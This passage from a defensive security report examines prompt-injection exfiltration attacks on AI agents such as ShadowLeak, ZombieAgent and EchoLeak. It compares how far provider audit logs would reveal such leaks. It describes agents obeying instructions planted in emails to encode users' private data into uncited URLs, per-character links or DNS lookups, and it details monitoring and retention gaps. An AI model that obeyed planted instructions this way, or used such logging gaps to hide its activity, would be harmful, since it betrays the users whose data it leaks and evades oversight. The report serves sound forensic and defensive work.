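Even so, there are good reasons to believe that the attacks worked. OpenAI fixed the ShadowLeak flaw and confirmed to The Record that it had received the report through its bug bounty programme (*OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent*). Bugcrowd got ZombieAgent to work independently of Radware. OpenAI and Anthropic each said they had already found one of the other problems themselves, and neither had an obvious reason to say so if the problem did not exist. PromptArmor's report on Rovo has weaker support, because Atlassian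 had thanked the company but not confirmed the flaw when PromptArmor published.

The commercial interest matters more for claims about scale and detection. In its press release, Radware (2025) cites ChatGPT's 5 million paying business users to indicate the "potential scale of exposure". Only those who had connected a mailbox or another source to Deep Research were vulnerable to the attack, and Radware does not estimate how many users had done so.

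According to the same press release, ShadowLeak "leaves no network level evidence", making it nearly impossible to detect "from the perspective of the ChatGPT business customer". The qualification about the customer matters because OpenAI, the mail service and the attacker may all hold records that the customer's network lacks. The planted email, which contains the attacker's address, also stays in the victim's inbox unless someone deletes it. Whether an investigator could use these traces depends on who kept them and for how long.

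Radware's claim that the user sees nothing may also be slightly too strong. While developing the attack, its researchers read parts of the model's reasoning as it worked and used them to find weaknesses. Some sign of the agent's activity was therefore visible, although few users would have followed it closely enough to become suspicious. PromptArmor says that the evidence is gone when a user reopens the Rovo chat later, which implies that some of it was visible while the task was running.

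### Has anyone used these attacks?

None of the reports on ShadowLeak, ZombieAgent or the Check Point findings identifies a real victim. Radware told The Record that it had not seen anyone exploit ShadowLeak, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that the disclosure "was not evidence of a public victim campaign". The same paper notes that Microsoft did not know of anyone using EchoLeak against customers. Researchers ran both AgentFlayer and EchoLeak against the actual products, so the term "theoretical attacks" in SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Targeted in Server-Side Data Theft Attack* is accurate only in the sense that nobody is known to have lost data.

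Some public database entries present security research as actual incidents. OECD's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter Vulnerability Enables Data Exfiltration via DNS* (2026), an entry in an online monitor of AI incidents, describes the research on Amazon's sandbox as "a realized security breach". OECD's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT Deep Research Agent Enables Gmail Data Theft* (2025) classes ShadowLeak as an incident, although it says there was no confirmed exploitation. Software wrote these descriptions, and neither is evidence of a theft. Fadilpašić's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (5 December 2026) reports three methods under the name ReLeak. The headline calls them a "campaign", but that word alone does not establish that anyone has lost data.

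The lack of known victims is less reassuring than it would be for an ordinary break-in. Companies usually discover a theft through their own logs or when the stolen data turns up somewhere. Their logs do not show a leak from a provider's server, and if the data turns up, the company may not be able to tell how it got out. A single name and address, for example, could have come from almost anywhere.

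Radware could say that it had not seen the ShadowLeak attack in use, but it had no access to the requests that OpenAI's servers made for other customers. Microsoft's statement about EchoLeak carries more weight because Microsoft runs both Copilot and the Teams service that relayed the data. OpenAI was in a similar position with ShadowLeak and could have searched whatever records it held for requests that matched Radware's example. In its statement to The Record, OpenAI welcomed the research but did not mention such a search.

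## What OpenAI and Anthropic let customers export

The network logs at Tom's company cannot show the request that carried Marta's address to the attacker, but the AI provider's records might. OpenAI and Anthropic both let some business customers export compliance logs, which record what users and assistants did. To find a leak in them, an analyst needs the URL of every page that the provider's computers requested during the task, which a log may lack even if it contains the whole conversation.

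### OpenAI's Compliance Logs Platform

OpenAI offers compliance exports to organisations on the ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu plans, according to its *Compliance API documentation*. To request data through the API, the customer's program identifies itself with a key that a workspace owner or administrator creates. Administrators can give a key access to some categories of log, such as app logs, but only an owner can give it access to conversation messages. A security team with a working key could therefore still be unable to read what an assistant wrote.

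OpenAI's main export is the Compliance Logs Platform. OpenAI groups events into files by type and time, and the customer's program lists recent files and downloads each one. OpenAI (2025) publishes a sample script for this. OpenAI adds new events but does not change old ones, so the files are better evidence than a view of a conversation's current state. A second interface, the Stateful Compliance API, provides that current view. It used to supply conversations too, but OpenAI released a replacement on the logs platform on 5 March 2026 and removed the old route on 5 June. Customers who had not updated their export programs by then would have stopped receiving conversations.

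Elastic, which sells software for storing and searching logs, publishes a list of the fields it extracts from these files. The list covers eight types of event. Three are administrative: sign-ins, the linking and unlinking of apps, and changes to roles and settings. One covers security scans by Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The other four record what people and assistants do in conversations, connected apps, Codex and workspace agents, which companies build and share inside ChatGPT.

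A conversation record covers a single message from the user or the assistant, and includes the text, the time, the user's identity, the conversation's title and a marker for temporary chats. For the assistant's messages, it also lists the tools the assistant used and the "URLs cited in the text". In a sample record from Sumo Logic, another log-analysis vendor, the assistant used "browser" and "python" and cited a web address. An analyst could tell from such a record that the assistant had browsed the web and which pages it had cited. Elastic lists no field for pages that the assistant opened but did not cite.

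A leaking request is unlikely to end up as a citation, especially if the planted instructions tell the assistant not to mention the page.

Elastic's list omits the addresses of uncited pages, but OpenAI's own records might still include them in a field that Elastic does not extract. Elastic's integration is at version 0.1.0 and does not cover everything OpenAI exports. Fivetran's *OpenAI Compliance Platform*, the documentation for another export tool, also lists a log for a spreadsheet plug-in and a table called "memory context". A customer can check by asking ChatGPT to open, but not cite, a page on the customer's own website and then searching the raw export for the address. OpenAI can evidently collect these addresses, because developers who use its web search tool can request every address the model consulted.

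The four activity logs differ in how much they record about each tool call. The table follows Elastic's field list.

| Log | What the assistant sent to the tool | What the tool returned | Web addresses requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation messages | Tool names only | No field | Cited pages only |
| App log | Full input | Full output | Only if one appears in the app's input or output |
| Codex log | Tool input | Tool result | Only if one appears in a tool's input or result |
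| Workspace-agent log | Connector and action name | Completion status | No field |

The app log is the most detailed record of what an assistant read. Elastic's sample records a search of the messaging service Slack, including the user, the conversation, the channel searched, the start date, the limit of 20 results and the user's approximate location. A separate event contains the app's response. For Tom's task, the log should therefore contain his mail search and may contain the messages it returned.

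The Codex log also records changes to network access, which help an analyst work out whether a coding task could reach the internet. Speakeasy's *OpenAI Compliance Logs* points out that tasks run in OpenAI's cloud send no telemetry from a user's device, so the log may be the only detailed record of them that a customer gets.

The workspace-agent log records less about tool calls. It shows which connector an agent called, which action it took and whether the call succeeded, but Elastic lists no field for the data sent to or returned by the connector. The app log may hold those details for the same call. The workspace-agent log also includes the agent's web search setting, but it does not list the searches the agent ran or the pages it opened.

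Audit logs can omit events they should contain. In November 2025, OpenAI split an internal service into smaller ones and set up one of them incorrectly, so it dropped audit events for part of the developer platform. A second fault had disrupted the monitoring, and OpenAI learned of the problem from a customer and opened an incident on 19 February 2026. Customers had an incomplete log for about three months, though the lost events were administrative records, not ChatGPT conversations. An alert for an unusual drop in events would help customers catch this kind of failure.

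### Anthropic's Compliance API

Claude Enterprise customers can export three main kinds of record through Anthropic's *Compliance API*: an Activity Feed, the contents of chats, and transcripts of sessions in agents such as Cowork and Claude Code. Companies that build their own software on Anthropic's developer platform can export only the Activity Feed, so their only record of Claude's browsing is whatever responses they have stored themselves.

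A typical entry in the Activity Feed records that a user created a chat, with the time, the user's email address and IP address, the browser and the chat's ID. The feed also covers logins, file uploads and administrative changes. It contains no prompts or responses, according to Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ*, so it would not show what Claude sent to a website. An investigator can still use the chat's ID to fetch the chat, and can use the time and IP address to match the entry with the company's own logs.

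Anthropic starts recording the feed only when a customer turns on the Compliance API, and it cannot fill in earlier events. According to Anthropic's course for administrators, the same applies to transcripts of sessions on users' own machines. A company that turns on the API after a leak will have neither the feed nor these transcripts for the day of the leak. It should still be able to export the chats, because Anthropic stores those as part of the service.

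Exported chats did not always include tool calls. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Chats* described the content of each message as text only. By June, Anthropic's *Apps* also listed tool calls and their results. An archive exported in the older format probably has no record of the tools Claude used.

In the newer format, a tool call contains the tool's name, its input and, for a connector, the address of the connector's server. A result contains the returned text, without images or links. The export cuts off both at 10,000 characters unless the customer asks for more, according to Anthropic's *채팅 메시지 조회*, the Korean version of its page on retrieving chat messages.

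Anthropic's documentation is less clear about whether ordinary chat records include calls to the web fetch tool. It defines a tool call in the export as a "Tool invocation requested by the assistant", which would cover a web fetch, so the address Claude opened is probably there. But the chat export documentation does not mention web fetch, and its example is a connector searching support tickets. As with ChatGPT, a customer could check by opening a harmless page, exporting the chat and looking for the address.

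Anthropic has also begun to combine chat and Cowork in a single product. When one of these combined chats continues in the cloud, the same chat record includes Claude's work there, in the form of tool calls and results. Anthropic's *Retrieve and delete chats, files, and projects* describes this coverage as a beta.

### Session transcripts

Session transcripts are Anthropic's most detailed record of what an agent did. Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* groups them by whether the session is local or remote. Local sessions run on the user's machine, in products such as Cowork's desktop version, Claude Code, Claude in Chrome and the Claude add-ins for Microsoft 365 and Google Docs. Remote sessions, which mostly run in Anthropic's cloud, are Cowork sessions that users start on the web or a phone, and sessions that they start by mentioning Claude in Slack.

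Anthropic builds the transcripts of local sessions from the requests that reach its servers, so it does not install anything on the user's device. A transcript can therefore miss activity on the device that the app never reported to Claude. This is less of a problem for server-side browsing, because Anthropic's own servers run the web fetch tool.

The transcripts include prompts, responses, and tool calls with their results. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* mentions the content of web tool calls. The input of a web fetch call is the URL Claude requested, and Anthropic does not mask URLs or personal data in local transcripts. If Claude put Marta's name and address into a URL during a Cowork session, both should be in the transcript.

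Web searches leave a less complete record. A local transcript includes the search query, but Anthropic replaces the results with a note that something has been left out and removes the citations from Claude's answer. An analyst could therefore see that Claude searched for "8 Harbour Row" but not which sites the search returned or which of them supported the answer.

By default, Anthropic returns only the first 10,000 bytes of each tool input, though the customer can request up to about 1 MiB. The default is enough for a web fetch because the tool limits the length of addresses. But if Claude writes a long script that contacts a website near the end, the address may be cut off. The shortened input is also no longer valid JSON, the format the customer's software expects, so a program that discards malformed entries would lose the beginning of the script as well.

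Interrupted responses could be a more serious gap. If the user cancels a request before Claude finishes, the local transcript omits the entire response, including any part already shown on screen. Claude can fetch web pages partway through a response, so a user who notices something odd and presses stop might leave the company without a record of the address Claude had just opened.

Some sessions have no transcript at all:

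- Claude Code sessions that run in the cloud, including scheduled ones.
- Claude Code sessions that use a developer's API key, or that reach Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry.
- Local sessions under zero data retention.
- Local sessions in products other than Cowork and Claude Code, if the organisation has turned on HIPAA readiness, a configuration for American health data.

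The first of these is the most important for server-side browsing, because the company has neither its own network records nor a transcript.

A company may choose zero data retention so that there is less stored data to steal, but it then has no transcript to consult if an agent leaks something during a local session. Anthropic returns the same "not found" response whether a local session fell under zero data retention, is too old, belongs to an organisation the key cannot read, or never existed, so the response doesn't show why a transcript is missing.

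### Cowork and OpenTelemetry

The Compliance API did not originally cover Cowork. Documentation from DataGrail, a vendor whose software connects to the API, still describes Cowork as not covered and advises against using it "in environments where compliance logging is required". Anthropic extended the API to Cowork and Claude Code during 2026, first as a beta for Claude Enterprise customers. Anthropic now describes coverage of both products as stable, although the API still does not cover cloud sessions of Claude Code.

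Customers on the Team plan, as well as Enterprise, can also monitor Cowork through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for sending records of a program's activity to a collection server. Cowork sends events to the customer's server as they happen, whereas the customer's software has to request records from Anthropic when it uses the Compliance API. The customer can then forward the OpenTelemetry events to a SIEM.

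According to Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, the events include every tool call, with the tool's name, the call's duration and whether it succeeded. They also show whether the user approved the action or Cowork proceeded under existing permissions. An identifier links all events from one prompt, so an analyst could see that Tom's request led to a mail search, then a web fetch, and that nobody approved the fetch by hand.

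In current versions, the events include the page's address only if an administrator has turned on the capture of tool details. The administrator does this through a policy on employees' devices, which applies to sessions that start in Claude Desktop, whether they then run on the computer or in the cloud. The policy does not affect sessions that start on the web or a phone, or scheduled tasks in the cloud, so for those the customer gets the tool's name but not the address it opened. Anthropic describes the captured tool inputs as "truncated summaries", so a long address may be incomplete.

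Enterprise customers can fill this gap with the transcripts, which cover Cowork on the web and on phones. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations* states that the API is available only to Claude Enterprise and developer-platform customers, so Team customers can't get the transcripts this way. If Tom's company were on the Team plan and he had started the task on his phone, OpenTelemetry could show that Claude had fetched a page, but not which one.

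The default also depends on the app version. Some older versions of Claude Desktop send prompts, responses and tool inputs unless an administrator has turned this off. A company might therefore receive full addresses from one employee's laptop and none from another's, and it could stop receiving them after a routine update.

### Delays and retention

None of these exports can stop a request, although Anthropic's inference hooks can block some activity before it happens. The exports help customers find a leak afterwards, but how well they do so depends on how soon the records arrive and how long they remain available.

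| Record | Time until the customer can get it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI compliance logs | Minutes | 30 days |
| Anthropic Activity Feed | Within 1 minute | 6 years |
| Anthropic chats | No published figure | Indefinitely, unless a user deletes the chat or the company sets a limit |
| Anthropic local session transcripts | Usually minutes | 6 years, or the company's own limit; at most 30 days with HIPAA readiness |
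| Anthropic remote session transcripts | No published figure | No default limit, but deletion removes them |
| Cowork OpenTelemetry events | As they happen | As long as the company keeps them |

OpenAI's promise of "minutes-level latency" comes from a December 2025 update to its *New compliance and administrative tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* (2024). The delay also depends on how often the customer's software requests new records. A company that downloads its logs once a night may not see an event until the next day.

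Fetching chats from Anthropic can take longer. The list of chats does not include their messages, so the customer's software must make at least one more request per chat. Anthropic allows 600 requests a minute across all the organisations in a company's account. If employees added to 30,000 chats in a day, downloading each once would take at least 50 minutes.

Requesting the newest records too soon can also leave gaps. Anthropic's *Design your compliance integration* warns that a program that downloads the Activity Feed in fixed blocks of time may miss an event if a block runs right up to the present and Anthropic has not finished processing that event. The program then moves on to the next block and never collects it. Anthropic advises customers to overlap the blocks and discard duplicates.

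A flaw can take longer than OpenAI's 30-day limit to become public. When Radware published *ZombieAgent* on 8 January 2026, a customer that had kept no copies could have retrieved logs only from 9 December onward, about one week before OpenAI's fix. Radware published ShadowLeak more than 30 days after the fix, so the logs still available would have covered none of the period in which that attack worked. OpenAI tells customers who need a longer history to download the logs continuously and store them themselves.

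Anthropic keeps records for longer by default, but users can remove some of them. When an employee deletes a chat, its messages and files disappear from the export, though the chat stays on the list with a deletion date. An employee who clears out old chats could therefore destroy evidence of a leak without knowing it. Deleting a remote Cowork session removes the whole transcript, but if a user deletes a conversation in one of the Microsoft 365 or Google add-ins, Anthropic keeps the transcript.

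A company can also shorten its own records by accident, because the retention limit it sets for chats applies to local transcripts too. That limit can be as short as 30 days, and Anthropic does not restore expired records if the company later lengthens it.

Anthropic also has an older export, a spreadsheet of audit events that owners can download. Anthropic says it covers the past 180 days and omits chat titles and contents. Like the Activity Feed, it would not show the address of a web request.

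### One uncited request in each export

Suppose the attacker's domain is new and on no list of hostile sites, the assistant encoded Marta's details before adding them to the web address, and its answer to Tom does not cite the page. Suppose also that the company had turned on every export available to it and nobody has deleted anything. The table shows what the company would find for each product Tom might have used.

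| Record | What it shows of Tom's task | The address that carried the data |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI conversation messages | Prompt, answer, names of tools and cited pages | No known field |
| OpenAI app log | The mail search and probably the emails it returned | Not shown, though the planted email may name the domain |
| Anthropic Activity Feed | That Tom created a chat, and when | Not shown |
| Anthropic chat record | Prompt, answer, mail search and the text it returned | Probably in the input of the web fetch call |
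| Anthropic Cowork transcript | The same, as a session | In the input of the web fetch call |
| Cowork OpenTelemetry events | Names, times and success of tool calls | Only with capture of tool details on, and possibly cut short |

With ChatGPT, the analyst could combine two logs. The conversation record may show that the assistant used its browser, and the app log may contain the attacker's email with the planted instructions. Together they would give good reason to suspect a leak, but they would not show whether the assistant obeyed. While developing ShadowLeak, Radware saw the assistant refuse, visit the attacker's site without sending the data, and leak the data. All three outcomes could leave much the same records in these logs.

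With Cowork, the analyst could answer that question from the transcript. They could read the address, decode the part after the domain and find Marta's details. The transcript would also show that the mail search came first, then the planted email in its results, then the web fetch.

Somebody still has to notice the address, and neither a blocklist nor DLP software is likely to help. Anthropic makes a similar point about staffing in its course for administrators: "a record no one reviews isn't actually a control." Neither export makes it easy to flag pages that an assistant opened but did not cite, because OpenAI's conversation records omit requests for uncited pages and Anthropic's local transcripts omit citations. A more practical rule for Anthropic's records would flag any domain that no assistant at the company had visited before, especially soon after a mail search. This would produce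 false alarms, since assistants often visit unfamiliar sites during research tasks.

A leak that spells out a word through the order of visits to harmless pages would be harder still to spot. In Anthropic's local transcripts, consecutive messages often have the same timestamp, and Anthropic tells customers to keep messages in the order it returns them. A SIEM that sorted them by time could put the visits in the wrong order and hide the word.

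Other leaks, like Check Point's use of DNS lookups, do not produce a web address. OpenAI's conversation record might list "python" among the tools, but Elastic's list has no field for the code or the lookups. Anthropic's local transcripts include the code Claude ran, up to the size limit, but not the code execution tool's output. An analyst might recognise a suspicious lookup in the code, but a script that builds the domain name as it runs would not contain the full name.

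Even a complete list of tool calls can show less than a network log. The input of a web fetch call is the address Claude requested, so it would not show a redirect to another site. An agent that browses by clicking may leave even less information, because the tool call could contain only a screen position. Anthropic's transcripts omit images, so the analyst would not have the screenshot showing what was at that position.

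## What Microsoft and Google let customers export

OpenAI and Anthropic reach Tom's mail through a connector to another company's service, whereas Microsoft and Google run both the mail service and the assistant. If Tom's company used Outlook with Microsoft 365 Copilot, or Gmail with Gemini, one provider would hold the record of the assistant opening Marta's email and any record of the web request that followed. An analyst would want to join the two records to show that the assistant read the email and sent the request while answering the same prompt.

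### The audit record of a Copilot prompt

Microsoft keeps its audit log in Purview, a suite of compliance and data security tools. If an organisation has auditing turned on, Microsoft's standard audit service adds a record whenever someone uses Copilot. The record gives the user, the time, the app and a list of what Copilot read. Each email, file or chat message on the list has an identifier, and may also have a name, an address, a sensitivity label and details of any policy that blocked access. For Tom's prompt, the list should contain both Marta's email and the attacker's.

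An entry can also have a flag showing that Microsoft detected a prompt injection in that item. If the attacker's email were flagged, the analyst would know where to start. A missing flag would prove little, because an attack that works has probably got past the detector.

The record also lists the plugins Copilot used. The value "BingWebSearch" in that list means Copilot consulted the public web. The record identifies the prompt and the response by number but does not include their text.

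In a sample record from Microsoft's *Copilot interaction events overview*, Copilot read a Word document and searched Bing in the same interaction. The record gives the document's full address in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service. The published format has no field for Copilot's search terms.

Purview can also log employees' use of other companies' assistants, and Microsoft charges for this based on the number of records. Some of these records come from DLP software in the browser or on the network, so they would not include requests made by the other company's servers.

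### Finding the search query

The audit log does not include the text of Copilot prompts and responses, which Microsoft keeps in a hidden folder in the user's mailbox. *Collecting Microsoft 365 Copilot Data with Microsoft Purview eDiscovery* (davidrobbins, 2026) therefore directs investigators to the mailbox.

*Introducing greater transparency and control for web search queries* (alexpozin, suhelp and arishojaswi of Microsoft, 2024) explains how to get from a Copilot audit record to the response it refers to. The analyst exports the audit records, filters them for "BingWebSearch" and copies the response's identifier, then retrieves that response with eDiscovery, Purview's tool for collecting evidence from mailboxes and files. According to Microsoft's *Investigate and delete Copilot activity with eDiscovery*, the exact text that Copilot sent to Bing appears next to the string "WebSearchQuery"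 in the exported file.

If Copilot had searched for "Marta Lindqvist 8 Harbour Row", the analyst could list the emails it had read, quote the query and use the shared identifier to link both to Tom's prompt. This is more reliable than matching records by user and time.

However, a keyword search of the mailbox for "Harbour Row" returns only messages containing those words, so it may miss the prompt that led to them. A premium option adds other messages from the same conversation within 12 hours of each match.

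Microsoft (2025) announced that administrators would be able to read the queries directly in DSPM for AI, the part of Purview that tracks AI use. The company needs a Purview licence, and the employee needs a licence for Microsoft 365 or Copilot. Suhel_Parekh (2025) states in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Web Search* that Microsoft logs every query Copilot sends. Tom could check the queries himself, but only in Copilot Chat and only for 24 hours.

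### Searches and page requests

Copilot may put personal details in a search during normal use. In one of Microsoft's examples, a user asks who their manager is and what public information exists about the manager. Copilot finds the manager's name in the company's data and searches Bing for it. Microsoft removes the user's and the organisation's identifiers from the query, and Copilot does not send whole emails or documents.

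The name still leaves the Microsoft 365 service as part of the query. Microsoft's usual data protection addendum, its HIPAA compliance and its EU Data Boundary, which governs where it handles European customers' data, do not apply to these queries. In a comment on the 2024 announcement, a customer asked how long Bing keeps the queries, and another later pointed out that the question was still unanswered.

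None of this delivers Marta's address to the attacker, because the search goes to Bing. The attacker needs a request to their own server, and a log of search queries would not show that request. The SearchLeak attack that Varonis published in June probably would not have left an incriminating query either, since it exploited a flaw that made Bing fetch a URL.

To find a request like that, the analyst would need the full address of every page Microsoft's computers opened. The audit record has an address field for each item Copilot read, but all of Microsoft's examples for that field are company files.

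Some evidence suggests that web pages also appear in the list of items Copilot read. KQL Search's *Monitoring Microsoft 365 Copilot Web Search Queries With Defender XDR*, a search written by Steven Lim in September 2024, looks for records in which Copilot used Bing and that contain a web address. According to Lim's notes, the addresses appear in that list. His search matches only addresses that begin with "http://", so it would miss a record whose addresses all begin with "https://", as most now do. It also does not show whether the list includes every page or only those that contributed to the answer.

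### Researcher

Researcher is Microsoft's counterpart to ChatGPT's Deep Research. It can combine web pages with a user's mail and files, so a leak like Tom's is easier to imagine with Researcher than with a quick Copilot search.

Office 365 IT Pros' *Auditing Claude Usage with the Copilot Researcher Agent* (2025) describes an independent test of Researcher's audit records. The author ran Researcher several times, with OpenAI's model and with Claude, and found that only some of the records listed sources. The author first suspected that the sources were missing whenever Researcher used Claude, but the record of a later run that appeared to use Claude listed them.

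The records did not name the model, so the author had to guess it from the number of messages. Microsoft's current list of fields includes the model's name, version and provider, so the records may now identify it. The test still gives companies good reason not to treat an empty list of sources as proof that Researcher opened nothing.

In October 2025, Microsoft added a version of Researcher that operates a computer. *Introducing Researcher with Computer Use in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (gauravanand, 2025) explains that Microsoft starts a temporary virtual machine in its own cloud for each conversation. The machine has a browser and a command line, but no connection to the customer's internal network or the user's device. Its requests to websites would therefore not pass through the customer's gateway.

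The announcement calls browser actions in this machine "fully auditable" but does not list the fields recorded. Microsoft's *Researcher with Computer Use admin configuration* covers who may use the feature and which sites it may open, but does not mention logs. Neither document states whether a customer can export the full address of each page. Microsoft evidently has the addresses at some point, because its software checks every page the browser opens and every network request from the command line for safety and relevance to the user's task.

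Researcher also has a text browser for reading pages quickly. The announcement describes it as an addition to the tools in the virtual machine, so the promise about auditing may not cover it. A company testing these records should try both browsers and the command line.

By default, Microsoft turns off access to the user's work data when the user selects Computer Use, which lowers the risk. If the administrator allows it, the user can turn that access back on, and the agent can then read private mail and open web pages in the same task.

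### Copilot Studio and Cowork

For agents that companies build in Copilot Studio, Microsoft puts the user, the time and a transcript identifier in the audit log and stores the conversation separately. DSPM for AI attempts to retrieve the text and links to whatever the agent read. Copilot Studio can record activity only for users with a Microsoft 365 licence, and Microsoft excludes some channels from logging. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that anonymous visitors' conversations with an agent produce no interaction record, because Microsoft logs interactions only for signed-in users.

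Copilot Studio agents can also operate a computer, and Microsoft documents the record of this activity much more fully than it documents Researcher's. An administrator can see the websites and applications the agent accessed, the credentials it used, and the time and screen position of each action. Unlike Anthropic's transcripts, the record also includes screenshots of the steps.

The documentation lists "websites" without specifying whether that means a site's name or the full address. This matters to Tom's company because the name would reveal the attacker's site but not what the agent sent there. A screenshot of the page might not show what the agent sent either.

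By default, Microsoft keeps these detailed logs for seven days in Dataverse, its database for business applications. Administrators can keep them indefinitely, and a separate setting sends logs of each run to Purview. The ordinary transcript keeps a basic log and screenshots regardless of the administrator's settings for the detailed logs.

Copilot Cowork shares a name with Anthropic's product and offers some of Anthropic's models, but it opens web pages in Microsoft's Edge browser on the employee's own device. Microsoft applies the company's existing browsing and DLP policies to it. The audit log records each browser task, but the typical events Microsoft lists for Cowork include the start of a task and not each page it visits. The company's secure web gateway can supply the page addresses if the device's traffic passes through it. The company then has to match the gateway's records to the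 audit log by user and time.

### When entries are missing

An analyst can join two records only if Microsoft wrote both. On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of the security-training company Pistachio noticed that Copilot sometimes returned information from a file without leaving the expected trace in the audit log. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes the gap as missing details in the records of Copilot's work with SharePoint files. An investigator could therefore have searched the log for a confidential document and found no sign that Copilot had opened it.

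Korman found the fault by accident while testing a product that depends on the log, as he recounts in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*. He reported it the same day, and by 10 July Copilot's behaviour had changed. On 2 August, Microsoft told him that it would release a full fix on 17 August and that he could publish from 18 August. Korman later learned that Michael Bargury of Zenity had reported the same flaw a year earlier.

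Microsoft rated the flaw "important", one level below "critical", and did not assign it a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities. It told Korman that it issues CVEs when customers have to act to protect themselves, and that this fix would reach them automatically. On 14 August it said it had no plans to tell customers about the problem.

That reasoning works poorly for an audit log, though it works for an ordinary software flaw, where a customer who already has the fix has little left to do. Customers could not restore the missing log entries, but they could have stopped treating the log as complete in investigations, lawsuits and compliance reports. Most of the affected records have now expired under Microsoft's standard retention periods, but copies that customers exported still have the gaps.

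Datadog, which sells log-monitoring software, found a second fault that summer. From at least 29 August 2025, Copilot Studio failed to record four kinds of administrative change that Microsoft's documentation listed as logged. Someone with permission to edit an agent could have removed its sign-in requirement, turned off a separate log of its conversations and published the result without creating audit entries for those actions. Microsoft fixed the fault by early October, but in November two of the four kinds of change were missing from the log again. When Datadog published its findings in March 2026, Copilot Studio was still not recording those two consistently, and Microsoft's engineers had not been able to reproduce the problem.

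Changes to Researcher's own settings may also go unrecorded. Topedia's *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview* (2026) reports that, in a test published in February, the audit log recorded administrative changes to Copilot Studio agents but not to Microsoft's prebuilt ones.

### Google's logs

Google Workspace, which includes Gmail and the file service Drive, records Gemini's reading in the logs of the services that hold the data. Google added Gemini's file access to the Drive log (Google, 2024). In September 2025, it added a "message content accessed" event to the Gmail log, which is recorded when Gemini reads a message on a user's behalf (Google, 2025). The event lists Gemini as the application, so an analyst can distinguish Gemini's reading from Tom's. In this example, the Gmail log should show Gemini opening both Marta's email and the attacker's.

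A different log of Gemini use records the action, the app and the feature, such as summarising a conversation in Gmail (Google, 2025). According to Google's *Gemini in Workspace Apps Activity Events*, this log begins on 20 June 2025 and keeps a rolling history of up to 180 days. Administrators can also send it to BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service (Google's *Export Gemini Audit logs to BigQuery*, 2025). In 2026, Google added audit logs for Gemini Notebook, which include the user, the IP address and details of the notebook (Google, 2026).

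The text of conversations is in Vault, Google's tool for legal searches and records. Suitebriar's *Google Vault now supports the Gemini app* reproduces Google's announcement that administrators can search prompts and responses by user and date and export them. The announcement concerns the Gemini app at its own web address, so a company would need to check whether Vault also holds prompts employees type into Gemini inside Gmail or Docs.

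An analyst could match the Gmail event, the Gemini event and the conversation by user and time. That would be enough if Tom had used Gemini only once that morning. If he had several conversations open, the analyst would need an identifier shared by all three records to be sure which prompt led Gemini to the attacker's email.

The web request is harder to account for. Gemini's Deep Research reads web pages to prepare a report, and an event showing that Tom used the feature may not list the addresses it opened. A company can run the same test as for ChatGPT's export by having Deep Research read a page on the company's own website, then searching the Gemini log and the Vault export for the page's address. It should also check the website's log, because Gemini might use a copy of the page that Google already holds and never contact the site. Gemini Enterprise, Google's separate platform for workplace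 agents, needs its own test.

### Microsoft and Google compared

"Unconfirmed" in the table marks a point that a customer should test or ask the provider about. It does not mean that the record is missing.

| | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|
| What the assistant read | Emails, files and other items, in Copilot's audit record | Messages and files, in the Gmail and Drive logs |
| Outbound requests | Exact Bing queries; websites for Copilot Studio's computer use; full addresses of all pages unconfirmed | Pages opened in browsing or Deep Research unconfirmed |
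| How to join the two | Message identifier, for Bing queries | User and time; common identifier unconfirmed |
| Prompts and responses | User's mailbox, through eDiscovery | Vault, for the Gemini app |
| Delay | Datadog allows 24 hours for Copilot Studio events | Audit logs unconfirmed; usage reports may take 2–3 days, according to Google's *Review Gemini usage in your organization* |
| Retention of audit records | 180 days, or 365 with the E5 licence; detailed computer-use logs 7 days by default | Up to 180 days for Gemini in Workspace apps |
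| Retention of conversations | The company's own policy | Unconfirmed |

Microsoft's retention policies and legal holds do not cover Copilot's memories. If an attacker hid instructions there, as Radware did in ChatGPT's memory with ZombieAgent, an employee tidying up their saved memories could delete the evidence, even after the company's lawyers had ordered everyone to preserve it.

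## Reconstructing a leak from the records that remain

Radware's report on ZombieAgent, published on 8 January 2026, described a flaw in ChatGPT. For at least 81 days the previous autumn, an email could have exploited it to make ChatGPT send private data to a stranger. OpenAI had fixed the flaw about three weeks before the report, but security teams still had to work out whether anyone had used it against their companies. They could not determine this from their firewall and gateway logs.

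Suppose Tom made his request to ChatGPT on 12 November 2025 and his company starts investigating in January. The company can still consult the mailbox, the log of apps employees have connected, the mail service's record of what those apps read, sign-in records and OpenAI's export.

### What the company can look up

An analyst can start with the planted email, because it should contain the attacker's domain. In Gmail, the analyst can search the logs for that domain without opening anyone's mail. According to Google's *Schema for Gmail logs in BigQuery*, the log lists the domains of links in each message's body. It also records when someone views a message, clicks a link in it or permanently deletes it. If Tom deleted the email in December, the log would still show that it had arrived and which domain it linked to.

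A real attacker is unlikely to reuse the domain from Radware's example email, so the team also has to look for emails that resemble it in structure. Radware's email contained a prewritten link for every letter and digit, plus one for spaces, for a total of 37 nearly identical addresses on one site. A version that kept the characters in order needed 36 links for each position in the text, or 360 for ten characters. Few genuine emails contain so many similar links. The Gmail log holds only domains, so the team has to search the text of the messages. This search would miss instructions in a shared file, which Radware used in two of its four attacks.

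The team then needs to know who had connected ChatGPT to their mail. Google's *OAuth log events* describes a log of who authorised which app, when and with what permissions. Google's *Access Evaluation log events* describes a separate log of how company policies affected an app's access, which may let the team rule out employees whose connection a policy had blocked. Google keeps OAuth events for six months. If Tom approved the connector a year ago, the approval is no longer in the log, even though the connector still works.

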